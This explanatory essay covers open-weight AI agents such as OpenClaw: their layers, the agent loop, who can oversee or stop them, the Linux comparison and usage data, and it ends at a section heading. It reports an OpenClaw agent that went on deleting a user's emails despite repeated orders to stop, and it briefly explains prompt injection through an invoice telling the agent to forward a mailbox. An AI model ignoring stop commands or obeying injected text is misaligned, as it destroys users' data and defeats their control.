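# Open-weight AI agents and the Linux comparison: the spread of capability, misuse and oversight

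## The parts of an open-weight agent, and how one runs

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a command or sending a message. An open-weight agent uses a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input text into output text. People who download them can run the model on their own machines without its developer, and can train it further for purposes the developer never had in mind.

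Open-weight models are several years old, but free programs for turning a model into an agent, above all OpenClaw, became popular in early 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, ranked OpenClaw in importance with Linux, the free operating system, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026). Whether the comparison is apt depends partly on what is free and open in such a system and on who else takes part when it runs, both of which differ from one part of the system to the next.

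### Four layers

The weights are the bottom layer of an open-weight agent. Companies that publish them include DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) in China, and Google (Gemma) and Nvidia (Nemotron) in the United States. A release is a set of large files on a public site such as Hugging Face. Some developers use a standard permissive licence, and others write their own terms.

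A file of weights needs serving software, which loads it into memory and answers requests sent to a network address. OpenClaw's documentation page *Local models* suggests llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio for a single machine, and vLLM or SGLang for heavy traffic. Llama.cpp and Ollama use the MIT licence, and vLLM and SGLang use the Apache licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the code. LM Studio is free of charge but proprietary. Most of these programs accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a user can replace a company's model with a local one by changing an address and a model name in a settings file.

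The agent framework, or harness, sits above the serving software. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, defines it as everything around the model, meaning the code that writes the prompts, executes tools, stores sessions and enforces guardrails. Companies, non-profits and individuals publish frameworks, mostly as open source. A framework's core is small. TinyAgent, a teaching example by Grootendorst and a co-author, turns a local Gemma 4 model into an agent in about 600 lines of Python. Production frameworks are far larger because they handle chat apps, long-term memory and recovery from errors. Even so, the framework is the easiest layer to rebuild from scratch, and the weights are by far the hardest.

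The top layer consists of skills and accounts. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as filing expenses. Anyone can write one. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes a public registry where OpenClaw users share skills and install them with a single command. According to OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*, every skill there carries the MIT-0 licence, which allows people to reuse it commercially without crediting its author. The registry accepts only text-based files, which include scripts.

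Accounts, which come with no licence, are the mailboxes, calendars, chat identities and payment services to which the user gives the agent a password or key. Most of what an agent can do in the world comes from them. They also matter for oversight because, unlike with everything beneath them, an outside company usually runs the service and can lock the account, whatever model the agent uses.

### One task, step by step

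Suppose that in early December someone sends their OpenClaw agent a Telegram message asking it to find last month's invoices and email a summary to their accountant. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documents what the framework does next.

The message reaches the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that stays running and receives messages from the user's chat apps. The gateway identifies which conversation the message belongs to and queues the job of handling it, so that two jobs cannot alter the same conversation at once.

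Then the framework assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It combines OpenClaw's standing instructions, descriptions of the installed skills and available tools, files of notes about the user, the earlier conversation and the new message. The model is stateless (it keeps no memory between requests), so it needs all of this every time. It can use the mailbox only because the context describes a tool for searching mail. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* ranks this assembly as the most consequential engineering decision in an agent, which seems fair, since the model can't work with anything the framework leaves out.

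The framework sends the context to the model, which produces text. This text can be an ordinary reply, but here it is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its parameters, such as "search mail for 'invoice', 1 to 30 November". The search doesn't run until the framework acts on the request. Small local models sometimes get the format wrong. When text only looks like a tool call, OpenClaw leaves it as text and logs a warning.

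The framework can block even a well-formed call. A plug-in may inspect each call before it runs, and the user can require approval for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. If nothing blocks the call, the framework runs the search with the user's credentials. It then shortens the result if it is too long, adds it to the conversation, and sends the enlarged context back to the model.

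The loop then repeats. The model might next call a tool to open nine attachments, then write a short script to add up the amounts, then call a tool to send the email. Eventually it produces a reply with no tool call, "Done, nine invoices, sent to your accountant", and the framework delivers that to Telegram, saves the transcript and stops. The default time limit for a run is 48 hours, so a job can take much longer than this one.

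The loop matters for oversight in two ways. First, the contents of the invoices passed through the model, so whoever operates the model could read them. Second, the text of the emails entered the same context as the user's instructions. If an invoice contained an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can happen with both open and closed models.

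### Who can see the task, and who can stop it

The same framework, with the same skills and accounts, can use a hosted model, or an open-weight model running on either a rented server or the user's own machine. The user may notice little difference between these setups, but they differ almost completely for the model's developer.

| Where the model runs | What its developer can see | What its developer can stop | Who else can intervene |
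|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers (hosted model) | The full context at every step | Any step, by refusal, filter or account ban | Mail, chat and payment services |
| Rented server, open weights | Nothing, unless the developer is also the host | Nothing after release | The hosting company; mail, chat and payment services |
| User's own machine, open weights | Nothing | Nothing after release | Mail, chat and payment services |

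With a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, each turn of the loop is a request to the company's servers. The company receives the user's instructions, the notes, and the text of the invoices. It can run automatic filters over all of it, keep records, decline a request, or close the account. But the framework runs on the user's side, so the company learns what a tool did only from the result sent in the next request.

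OpenClaw's framework runs on the user's machine, but if it calls a hosted model, every document the agent opens still goes to the company that runs the model. This qualifies both the description of OpenClaw as local and the promise, in the announcement of its foundation, of an agent that runs on the user's machine and "answers to you and you alone".

When a user runs an agent on a rented server, the model's developer and the server's operator are separate parties. The user may rent a bare machine and install vLLM on it, or may buy access from a firm that serves open-weight models to many customers. Such a firm receives the full context, much as a hosted provider does, and can impose its own filters. A company that rents out bare machines normally monitors bills and complaints rather than prompts, but it can switch a machine off. The developer of the weights does not learn of the task in either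 case. A customer who loses one host can take the same weights to another, which a customer of a hosted model cannot do.

There is an exception that may cover many people, because developers of open-weight models often sell access to them as well. DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily users of its own agent framework on its official service as of November 4, 2026, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. DeepSeek can see and stop what these people do, as OpenAI can with its customers, even though the framework is open source and the company is known for open weights.

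When a model runs on the user's own machine, nobody else operates it. Ordinary hardware can be enough. OpenClaw can install llama.cpp and choose a model that fits the machine, and its smallest ready-made configuration needs 8 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 9 to 12 billion parameters for a card with 12 to 16 gigabytes. Nvidia also asks for room for at least 32,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one), because an agent's instructions, tools and history take up space before the task begins. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a model that can answer a short question may still fail at a full agent task.

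The documentation also states that local models do not come with the safety filters of hosted providers. The developer influences a local model only through what training put into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Such tendencies come with the download, but the developer cannot strengthen them in copies that people already have, and users can try to train them away.

Many real set-ups mix these arrangements. OpenClaw's documentation gives sample settings that use Claude first and switch to a local model on any turn when the hosted service returns an error. It also describes a router that keeps short prompts on the local model and sends only oversized ones to a hosted model. A company that serves one part of such a task sees only that part. If the company banned the account, the framework would presumably treat the ban as an error and continue the run with the local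 model. A written refusal is not an error, so it probably would not trigger the switch, though a user could resend the request to the local model by hand.

### OpenClaw and its rivals

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It later became CLAWDIS and then Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" infringed its Claude trademark, and Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on January 27, 2026. He renamed it OpenClaw on January 30, a date that Willison (2026) confirmed from the project's version history.

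The renaming coincided with a surge of attention, helped by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the same week. Security analysts were appalled, but in under four months OpenClaw collected more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and overtook React, a standard tool for building web pages, The Next Platform reported. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so the count measures interest better than use.

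As OpenClaw became popular, Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server and had offers from several companies, including a personal approach from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026). He chose OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the hire on February 15 and said that OpenClaw would live on in a foundation with OpenAI's support. Some critics asked whether a project built to keep personal data out of corporate clouds had sold out.

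The foundation now exists as an American non-profit with a full-time staff, and it has committed to keeping the code under the MIT licence. Its independence is harder to judge. By the foundation's own account, Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", while leading a team at OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI is also a major donor, although the University of Michigan gave more. The licence limits how much this can matter, because if OpenAI's interests ever distorted the project, anyone could copy the code and continue it under another name.

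Development has sped up since. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, included work from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and about half of all the code changes OpenClaw had ever accepted (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*). The release simplified installation, so newcomers can start with an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription or a local model. Red Hat, which sells and supports open-source software for businesses, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). More versions followed in October.

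OpenClaw is no longer the only choice, and the alternatives differ mainly in how much they wrap around the same loop.

Pi, a coding agent with few built-in parts, is the most minimal of the four frameworks Grootendorst compared. Other projects use it as a component. *The Agent Loop*, a guide to OpenClaw's code, shows OpenClaw's agent loop running on Pi's core with OpenClaw's own features around it, though OpenClaw may have changed this since.

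OpenCode is also a coding agent. It puts the agent in a server that several different interfaces can share.

Hermes Agent is OpenClaw's closest competitor as a personal assistant. Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, launched it in February 2026 under the MIT licence. Its distinctive feature is writing and refining skills from its own experience. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that Hermes overtook OpenClaw in daily tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. It also reports that some users find Hermes wasteful with tokens, which would inflate that measure. To ease switching, the set-up program looks for an existing OpenClaw installation and offers to import its memory, skills and many of its settings, according to Nous Research.

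DeepSeek Harness was released in August 2026 as a preview for developers, under the MIT licence according to i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable plug-in*. Every part of the framework is replaceable, including the loop itself. It records everything the model receives, along with every tool call and result, in a log that the software only adds to. This log would make an investigator's work much easier, but whoever runs the agent holds it. Three days after release, noze's *DeepSeek Harness* examined the code and found no way to run a model locally, although users could connect the framework to their own model-serving program.

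Grootendorst argues that the choice of harness may affect an agent's output at least as much as the choice of model. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests caution about crediting or blaming the model alone for what an agent does.

### Open weights are not open source

The frameworks are open source, but most of the models are not, although people often use the term for all of this. The difference affects what outsiders can check.

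The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code that trained and runs the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves may stay private where the law or privacy demands it. This last requirement, in effect a recipe, is the one that developers skip. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships it. (The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this finding come from the older definition for software, which makes no mention of training data. The finding makes sense only against the newer one.)

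A permissive licence sets out what people may do with the files they receive, but it does not give them the files that the developer kept back. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Initiative approves for software, but that this does not make them open source AI.

Full disclosure is possible. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, which must therefore fall outside the sixteen. But commercial developers have reasons to disclose less, including lawsuits over copyrighted training text and the value of the training recipe to competitors.

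Weights are enough to run a model, test it, compress it and train it further, which is all that someone who wants an agent to sort invoices is likely to need. They are not enough to find out what the model was trained on, or to rebuild it without a feature the developer put in. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes a stricter standard than open weights, argues that the original developer's decisions therefore become everyone's defaults, and that users may be unable to audit or secure a model fully. A programmer who distrusts part of Linux can read the source code, change the offending line and rebuild the system. Someone who distrusts a model's behaviour has no such line to change, but can train the model further and test whether the behaviour has gone.

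## The comparison with Linux, tested against history

The framework is the part of an open-weight agent that most resembles Linux, since anyone can read and change its code, and it is the part Huang compared to Linux. In his keynote at Nvidia's annual conference on March 16, 2026, Huang called OpenClaw the most popular open source project in human history. He said that in a few weeks it had "exceeded what Linux did in 30 years", according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). He also called it "the operating system for personal AI" in a press statement quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*.

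### The claim at full strength, and who gains from it

An operating system shares out a computer's memory, files and devices among the programs running on it. Huang argued in the keynote that OpenClaw does the equivalent for an agent, because it manages files and tools, schedules jobs, starts sub-agents and handles incoming and outgoing messages. He told analysts that open source releases often seem like toys at first, but that OpenClaw "has all of the properties of a computing system" (Constellation Research, *Nvidia GTC 2026*, 2026). OpenClaw does perform the functions he listed, but it is an ordinary program that runs on macOS, Windows or Linux, so the comparison makes most sense as a claim about its role as a common layer on which everyone else builds.

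The economic argument for that role is better than the technical one. By the 1990s personal computers from different makers were nearly interchangeable. Most of them ran Microsoft's Windows, which became the standard for which other companies wrote software. If AI models are becoming interchangeable too, the layer above them could become a similar standard, but an open one. *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026) reports several versions of this view. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester said that attention was moving from models to frameworks, and the computer scientist David Bader compared the model to an engine and the framework to the car. Huang said that any company can branch from OpenClaw, and that contributions to a shared foundation compound over the years, as they did for Linux and for Kubernetes, the standard open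 source system for running programs across many servers (Fierce Network).

Models have become more interchangeable since then, but only partly. RedMonk's industry analysis *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (September 2026) puts Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index, at roughly half the cost. K3 ranked only tenth on a more practical test of agent work.

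A bigger difficulty is that frameworks are, if anything, easier to replace than models. Windows held its position because programs written for it would not run elsewhere. OpenClaw's users can leave more easily, because Hermes Agent will import their skills and memory. Vanian reports that Gavriel Cohen, an Israeli developer, found that OpenClaw mixed up separate WhatsApp groups. Cohen built a replacement, NanoClaw, in a few days with Anthropic's coding agent, and has since founded a company around it. If models and frameworks are both easy to replace, being the layer everyone uses may not be worth much, and the money goes to whatever remains scarce.

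Nvidia sells computing hardware, which has been scarce. In the same keynote, Huang forecast $1 trillion in chip sales, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported, and imagined giving every Nvidia engineer a yearly budget of AI tokens worth about half their base pay. An agent that works for hours consumes far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question, whichever model it uses. Huang's July letter against restrictions on open models, which the Linux Foundation signed, also served Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

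Investors also gain. *OpenClaw is Emerging as Linux for Agents* (2026), by the venture capital firm Mayfield, lists seven kinds of company that the firm expects to grow up around OpenClaw, as businesses did around Linux. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes a general pattern of "layer defense", in which a company that profits from one layer pays for openness in another. These interests are a reason to check the adoption figure, though they don't make Huang wrong.

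### What the adoption figures count

Huang gave no source for the figure in the keynote. Earlier in March he had called OpenClaw "the single most downloaded open source software in history" and said that it took three weeks to pass Linux, according to Wccftech's *OpenClaw Did in 3 Weeks What Linux Took 30 Years to Achieve*. The public figure that best fits this timing is GitHub stars, not downloads. OpenClaw Report (2026), an unofficial site, recorded OpenClaw passing Linux on February 22, by 218,261 stars to 218,260, 90 days after OpenClaw's first release. "Three weeks" is about right only if counted from the surge in late January.

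The thirty-year figure is also wrong. Griffiths (2026) points out in *OpenClaw Just Passed React* that GitHub introduced stars in August 2012. Linux had therefore collected its stars over less than fourteen years. The GitHub copy that collected them is also a mirror, and Linux's developers work elsewhere, sending one another changes by email.

People mostly star GitHub projects out of curiosity. Griffiths found that only seven of the twenty most-starred projects were software that a person could install. The rest were mainly reading lists and tutorials, along with 996.ICU, a protest by Chinese programmers against overwork, which gained 250,000 stars in about three months in 2019. GitHub has also grown, so four or five times as many people could star a project that becomes famous today as could star React when it launched in 2013. Rapid growth in stars can also stop. AutoGPT, an earlier agent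 program, reached 150,000 within months in 2023 and then levelled off. OpenClaw has not levelled off, and had about 389,000 by September, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post.

A download count would be a closer measure of adoption, since it records how often computers fetched a copy. But automated systems that rebuild software many times a day inflate it, and it misses preinstalled copies. Nobody has such a count for Linux, because most people receive Linux inside something else, such as a phone, a router or a rented server. Huang's "most downloaded" claim therefore can't be checked against a Linux figure.

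The comparison needs a count of installed systems. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put OpenClaw's installations in the millions within days of its surge. An installation shows that somebody set the program up once, not that they kept using it. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) notes that Linux runs most of the world's computers, including most phones and web servers. That means billions of machines, so even if the *Agents Unleashed* figure is taken at face value, OpenClaw had perhaps a thousandth of the reach of Linux when Huang spoke. Griffiths, who runs OpenClaw and is enthusiastic about it, still considers Linux the more important project by far.

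### How Linux spread

People shared source code long before Linux. Makers of early mainframes gave it to customers along with the hardware. According to *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026), the telephone company AT&T licensed Unix, an operating system from its Bell Labs, to universities in the 1970s for between $150 and $800, and the universities modified it freely. Companies stopped sharing source code as software became a business, and Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, objected. Siegel (2026), who had the office next door, recalls Stallman's view that everyone should be free to use source code, learn from it and improve it. Stallman began writing a free replacement for Unix in the 1980s, and in 1989 he published the GNU General Public License (GPL) to protect such work.

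The replacement still lacked a working kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released one in September 1991. His first licence forbade people to charge for it, but in early 1992 he adopted the GPL. The GPL allows anyone to sell copies, but whoever distributes a modified version must offer its source code on the same terms.

A kernel is of little use alone. From about 1993, projects and companies assembled distributions, which combine the kernel with thousands of other programs. The distributions' maintainers check that the programs work together, and they deliver updates. Red Hat built a business on selling support for its distribution. Its co-founder Bob Young told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that "what we really sell to our customers is control", since a customer who disliked Red Hat's service could go elsewhere and keep the software.

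Large companies followed. IBM said in late 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the next year, mainly because it could sell machines and services to go with it. Cheap computers with Intel chips and Linux took over work from Sun Microsystems' expensive servers, and Oracle agreed to buy Sun in 2009 for about $7.4 billion. The blogger peteridah, who later worked at Red Hat, argues in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google and Amazon, which no longer had to rent an operating system, and that open source above all "reduced the cost of trying". Competitors came to maintain the kernel together. Intel and AMD, for example, each maintain the code for their own chips.

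On desktop computers, Linux never got beyond a few per cent of users. People bought machines with Windows already installed, and the programs they needed ran on Windows. Linux succeeded where professionals chose the software and ran it for others. It reached ordinary people in large numbers only through Android, where Google and the phone makers decide most of what the owner sees. Huang's phrase "the operating system for personal AI" fits this history poorly, because Linux did worst where individuals had to choose and maintain the software themselves.

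Huang's claim about speed holds up better if it concerns corporate backing. Linux was about nine years old when IBM committed $1 billion to it. OpenClaw had Nvidia engineers working on its security within four months and Red Hat as a sponsor within ten.

### Framework and model, point by point

Much of Linux's reputation for security comes from people outside the project reading its code. Outsiders can read OpenClaw's code too, but version 2.0 introduced so many changes at once that probably no one has read them all.

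Outsiders cannot read a model's weights to find out where a behaviour came from. Nobel and colleagues give the example of language models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, though outsiders can only guess. They can still test how a model behaves, and thousands of them will find problems that one company's staff missed. The comparison with Linux therefore holds for the framework, but for the model it extends only to testing.

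Someone who improves an open source program can submit the change to the main project, through a pull request, or keep it in a separate copy, called a fork. Maintaining a fork takes continual work, because somebody has to refit the change to every new version of the main project. This is a large part of why Intel and AMD send their work to the main Linux kernel, where everyone benefits from it. OpenClaw attracts contributions from hundreds of people in the same way. But Linux's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code, while OpenClaw's MIT licence lets a company sell an improved version and keep the source code secret.

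With models the expense remains and the remedy is missing. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by training one of Moonshot's Kimi models further, as A Letter a Day reports. It cannot simply move that training onto Moonshot's next model, whose weights are different, and has to repeat the work. Moonshot, for its part, could not review Cursor's changes as a patch, since they consist of billions of altered numbers. (Developers sometimes average the weights of models that share a base, but they find out what they have made only by testing it.)

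Nobel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that neither pull requests nor true forks were possible without the training data. They argued that no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Meta's own Llama 3. Judging by Cursor's Composer 2, they underestimated derivatives, which can be serious commercial products. But Cursor still depends on someone else for its next base model, and that dependence was their main point.

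The closest thing to shared maintenance of a model is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced at the March conference. Fierce Network reports that Nvidia and the French company Mistral develop a base model together, while other members contribute data, tests and expertise. Because the contributions come from eight founding companies and go in before training, the coalition resembles an industry consortium more than the Linux mailing list.

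Even among frameworks, AI may be weakening the habit of merging changes into a shared project. In O'Reilly's account, Mario Zechner gave his minimal agent Pi the command "/quit", where rival programs use "/exit". Users keep submitting changes to add "/exit", but Zechner refuses them all and suggests that users ask Pi to add the command to their own copies. If an agent can maintain a private change for almost nothing, the expense that pushed Intel and AMD to cooperate shrinks, and the compounding that Huang expects could be weaker than it was for Linux. This anecdote and NanoClaw are weak evidence for a trend, and the number of people contributing to OpenClaw is evidence against it.

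The layers differ most in cost. Linux is free to copy and costs little to run beyond the price of the machine, and thousands of people and companies could share the work of writing it because the work divides into small pieces. The same is true of a framework. Weights are also free to copy, but a large training run needs one organisation with a great deal of money, and the trained model uses computing power for every answer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it impractical to run at home. Smaller models can run on home computers, so open weights have reduced "the cost of trying" for some tasks but not others.

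Somebody therefore has to keep paying. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk concludes that open weights are a tactic, not a business model. Nvidia can recover the cost through chips, Google through advertising and cloud services, and Chinese developers partly through state support, including an $8 billion national fund. If the sponsor of a model family loses interest, users keep the last release, but it quickly becomes outdated, whereas Linux loses much less when a contributor leaves.

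*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues on similar grounds that open source AI needs publicly funded infrastructure and institutions. One attempt to provide these is Current AI, a partnership that has raised roughly $400 million of a planned $2.5 billion from the French government, companies and charities, according to O'Reilly. The sum is substantial, but it is spread over five years and many components, and a single developer can spend as much on its models alone.

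A fourth difference, which applies to the whole agent, is that the model chooses the commands. A Linux command can destroy a disk, but it has the same effect each time, and a programmer can find out why. Willison reproduced the messages of an OpenClaw user who had asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting emails. The user wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to clear out the inbox.

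The model produced valid tool calls and OpenClaw's framework carried them out, but no line of the framework's code directed the agent to ignore its user. Here the comparison with Linux fails for both the model and the framework, because reading all the code would not have revealed what the agent was going to do. Supporters of the comparison largely accept this. Mayfield's essay distinguishes OpenClaw from Linux by its ability to act, and Huang warned in the keynote that an agent on a company network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside. The usual response is to put limits around the model, as an operating system limits its programs. Nvidia's NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw for businesses, runs the agent in an isolated environment with rules about what it may access.

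The comparison with Linux holds for security fixes to OpenClaw, but not for fixes to open-weight models. When Linux developers fix a flaw, the distributions send the fix to their users, many of whom receive it automatically. OpenClaw can issue fixes too, though in both cases some people never install them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot alter the copies that people already have. RedMonk likewise describes the release of such models as irreversible.

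Nobody can recall an old version of Linux or of an open-weight model. A flaw in Linux mostly endangers the person running it, who has every reason to update. But if a model's flaw is that it helps with something harmful, the person running it may want that help and ignore the new version. Updates protect people who want protection, which includes most users of Linux and OpenClaw but not the users of open-weight models who worry governments most.

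### Whether open agents stay open, and for whom

The comparison with Linux therefore fits frameworks well, except for the way agents act, but fits models poorly. Three critics doubt that even a close fit would be reassuring.

In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (Battelle Media, 2026), the technology writer John Battelle argues that openness does not last. He writes that home computers, web browsers, mobile phones and social networks all began with people tinkering and ended in the hands of a few corporations, and that OpenClaw has gone the same way faster than any of them. OpenAI hired Steinberger and is one of the donors to OpenClaw's foundation, but Battelle overstates this when he writes that OpenAI "acquired" OpenClaw and controls the foundation. He is more accurate in recalling that OpenAI itself began as a non-profit and did not stay one in spirit.

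Linux is the obvious counterexample, and O'Reilly adds the Apache web server. In 1995 people expected either Netscape or Microsoft to control the web. Both packed their web servers with features, while Apache, which was open source, stayed small and let outsiders add whatever they wanted. Apache won within a few years. O'Reilly accepts that computing markets tend to close, much as Battelle describes, but argues that they stay open when people can easily swap one component for another. An open source licence alone does not achieve this. Unix attracted a community under a proprietary licence, while the open source office suite OpenOffice, built as a single block, never drew much of one.

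By that standard, frameworks are doing well. But O'Reilly also describes how they could lose importance while staying fully open. With each new version, the leading closed models take over more of the behaviour that developers used to control through prompts and settings. An open framework is worth less if developers have less to change in it. This seems a more realistic threat to OpenClaw than a takeover.

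Battelle's pessimism fits models better. When Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux in 2024, he predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken commercial Unix. But Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without weights in spring 2026 and had still not published them by early September. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. OpenAI, however, released open weights again in 2025 after closing its models with GPT-3 in 2020, and about half of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are open in some form.

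Shreeharsh Kelkar, who writes about computing and society, asks who benefits when software does stay open. Kelkar argues that the free software movement set out to give freedom to computer users but ended up giving it to developers. This happened without anyone betraying the cause, because the people who found shared code most useful had other goals. The history of Linux supports this. Android phone owners have every right to study the code their phones run on, but for nearly all of them this changes nothing. Kelkar advises supporters of open-weight AI to decide whom they want to free.

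Agents might turn out differently, since people can instruct them in ordinary language. Griffiths mentions a mother who has OpenClaw run shopping lists and children's activities through a WhatsApp group, and Zechner's answer about "/exit" assumes that users can change a program by asking it. People who cannot program have never had that sort of control over Linux. Yet somebody still has to install the agent, secure it and notice when it goes wrong. Jay Goldberg, a financial analyst who tried OpenClaw on a new Mac Mini and liked it, told Vanian that it was "janky" and "incredibly insecure". *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) reports that one group at a Linux Foundation forum in February expected most users not to host their own agents, and wanted larger organisations to take on accountability for them. If the group is right, open agents will reach most people much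 as Linux did, inside a company's product.

Jerry Chen, a venture capitalist, told Vanian that OpenClaw may become the Linux of agents or may be "just the first of many open and closed-source agentic operating systems". Chen's firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic, which sells models and would lose if an open framework made them interchangeable. Events so far favour Chen's second possibility. Hermes Agent had 243,000 stars by September, according to ClawBeat, and had overtaken OpenClaw on at least one measure of use. The software directory OpenAlternative's *NemoClaw* lists closed competitors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenClaw could still become the Linux of agents, since it is barely a year old and Linux also had rivals in its first years, including free versions of Unix that were technically more mature.

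Having many competing products matters less if they share the same connections, and open agents already have a neutral body to look after them, which Linux acquired only gradually. The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an agent to tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed Goose, an agent framework. By October 22, 2026, the foundation had ten projects (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). The newest include Anthropic's format for skills and an OpenAI template that makes it easier to switch between model providers. Hugging Face and Alibaba each contributed software for the isolated environments in which developers train agents.

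This is a fair answer to Battelle on the connections, because a company that has handed over a standard cannot easily close it again. O'Reilly, who is sympathetic, calls the arrangement "at least a partial guarantee" of independence. The donors still have influence. OpenAI modelled its template on its own interface, so the neutral standard suits OpenAI's customers best. The foundation also makes Chen's question less pressing, since a user whose skills and tools work everywhere can change frameworks without starting again.

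It does less for Kelkar's users, most of whom will never read a protocol. None of the three founding projects or the four new ones is a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have given away the connections around their models but kept the weights of their best models private, as one would expect from companies that make their money from the models.

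## Usage statistics and surveys: who runs open models

GitHub stars measured curiosity about OpenClaw better than use of it. Usage data is better for the models that agents run on, because much of their traffic passes through companies that count it. Hugging Face also counts downloads, and a May 2026 survey collected answers directly from developers. All of these sources are weakest on models running on users' own machines, the case that matters most for oversight.

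### Traffic through routing services

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In August 2026, eight of its top ten models by token volume were open-weight, seven of them from Chinese developers, according to Mozilla.

A large share of tokens need not mean a large share of users. The Indian newspaper Business Standard (2026) noted that open models do a disproportionate amount of token-heavy work, such as coding and running agents, while closed models dominate everyday chat. Counting requests instead of tokens removes part of this effect, and an open model leads by that measure too. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had been first in weekly requests for 51 weeks. But an agent sends a new request at every turn of its loop, so counting requests still favours models that do agent work.

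OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. A developer who has settled on Claude or GPT can buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The main reason to use OpenRouter is to compare or switch between models, and people who do that are more likely to try a cheap new one. Mozilla labels its chart "routed traffic only". Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows the same rankings, writes that open models "still represent a fraction of overall inference", that is, of all model use.

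Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Its traffic comes from applications already in use, so it should contain less experimentation. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 36% in July and less than 10% in December 2025 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). The makeup of OpenRouter's customer base therefore doesn't fully explain the lead of open-weight models there.

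Vercel probably understates the open-weight share. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), which covers July, counts only four developers as open-weight: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The open-weight share therefore leaves out tokens that customers sent to Alibaba's Qwen or Nvidia's Nemotron.

Open-weight models' share of customers looks much smaller than their share of tokens. In June, when they had 29% of the gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The token figure includes customers of every size, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest heavy use by a minority more than a general switch to open models.

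The shares also change very fast. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Of the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, according to Vercel. Customers can switch models on the gateway by changing one line of code, so one month's majority is weak evidence about the next year.

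### More than half the tokens, a seventh of the money

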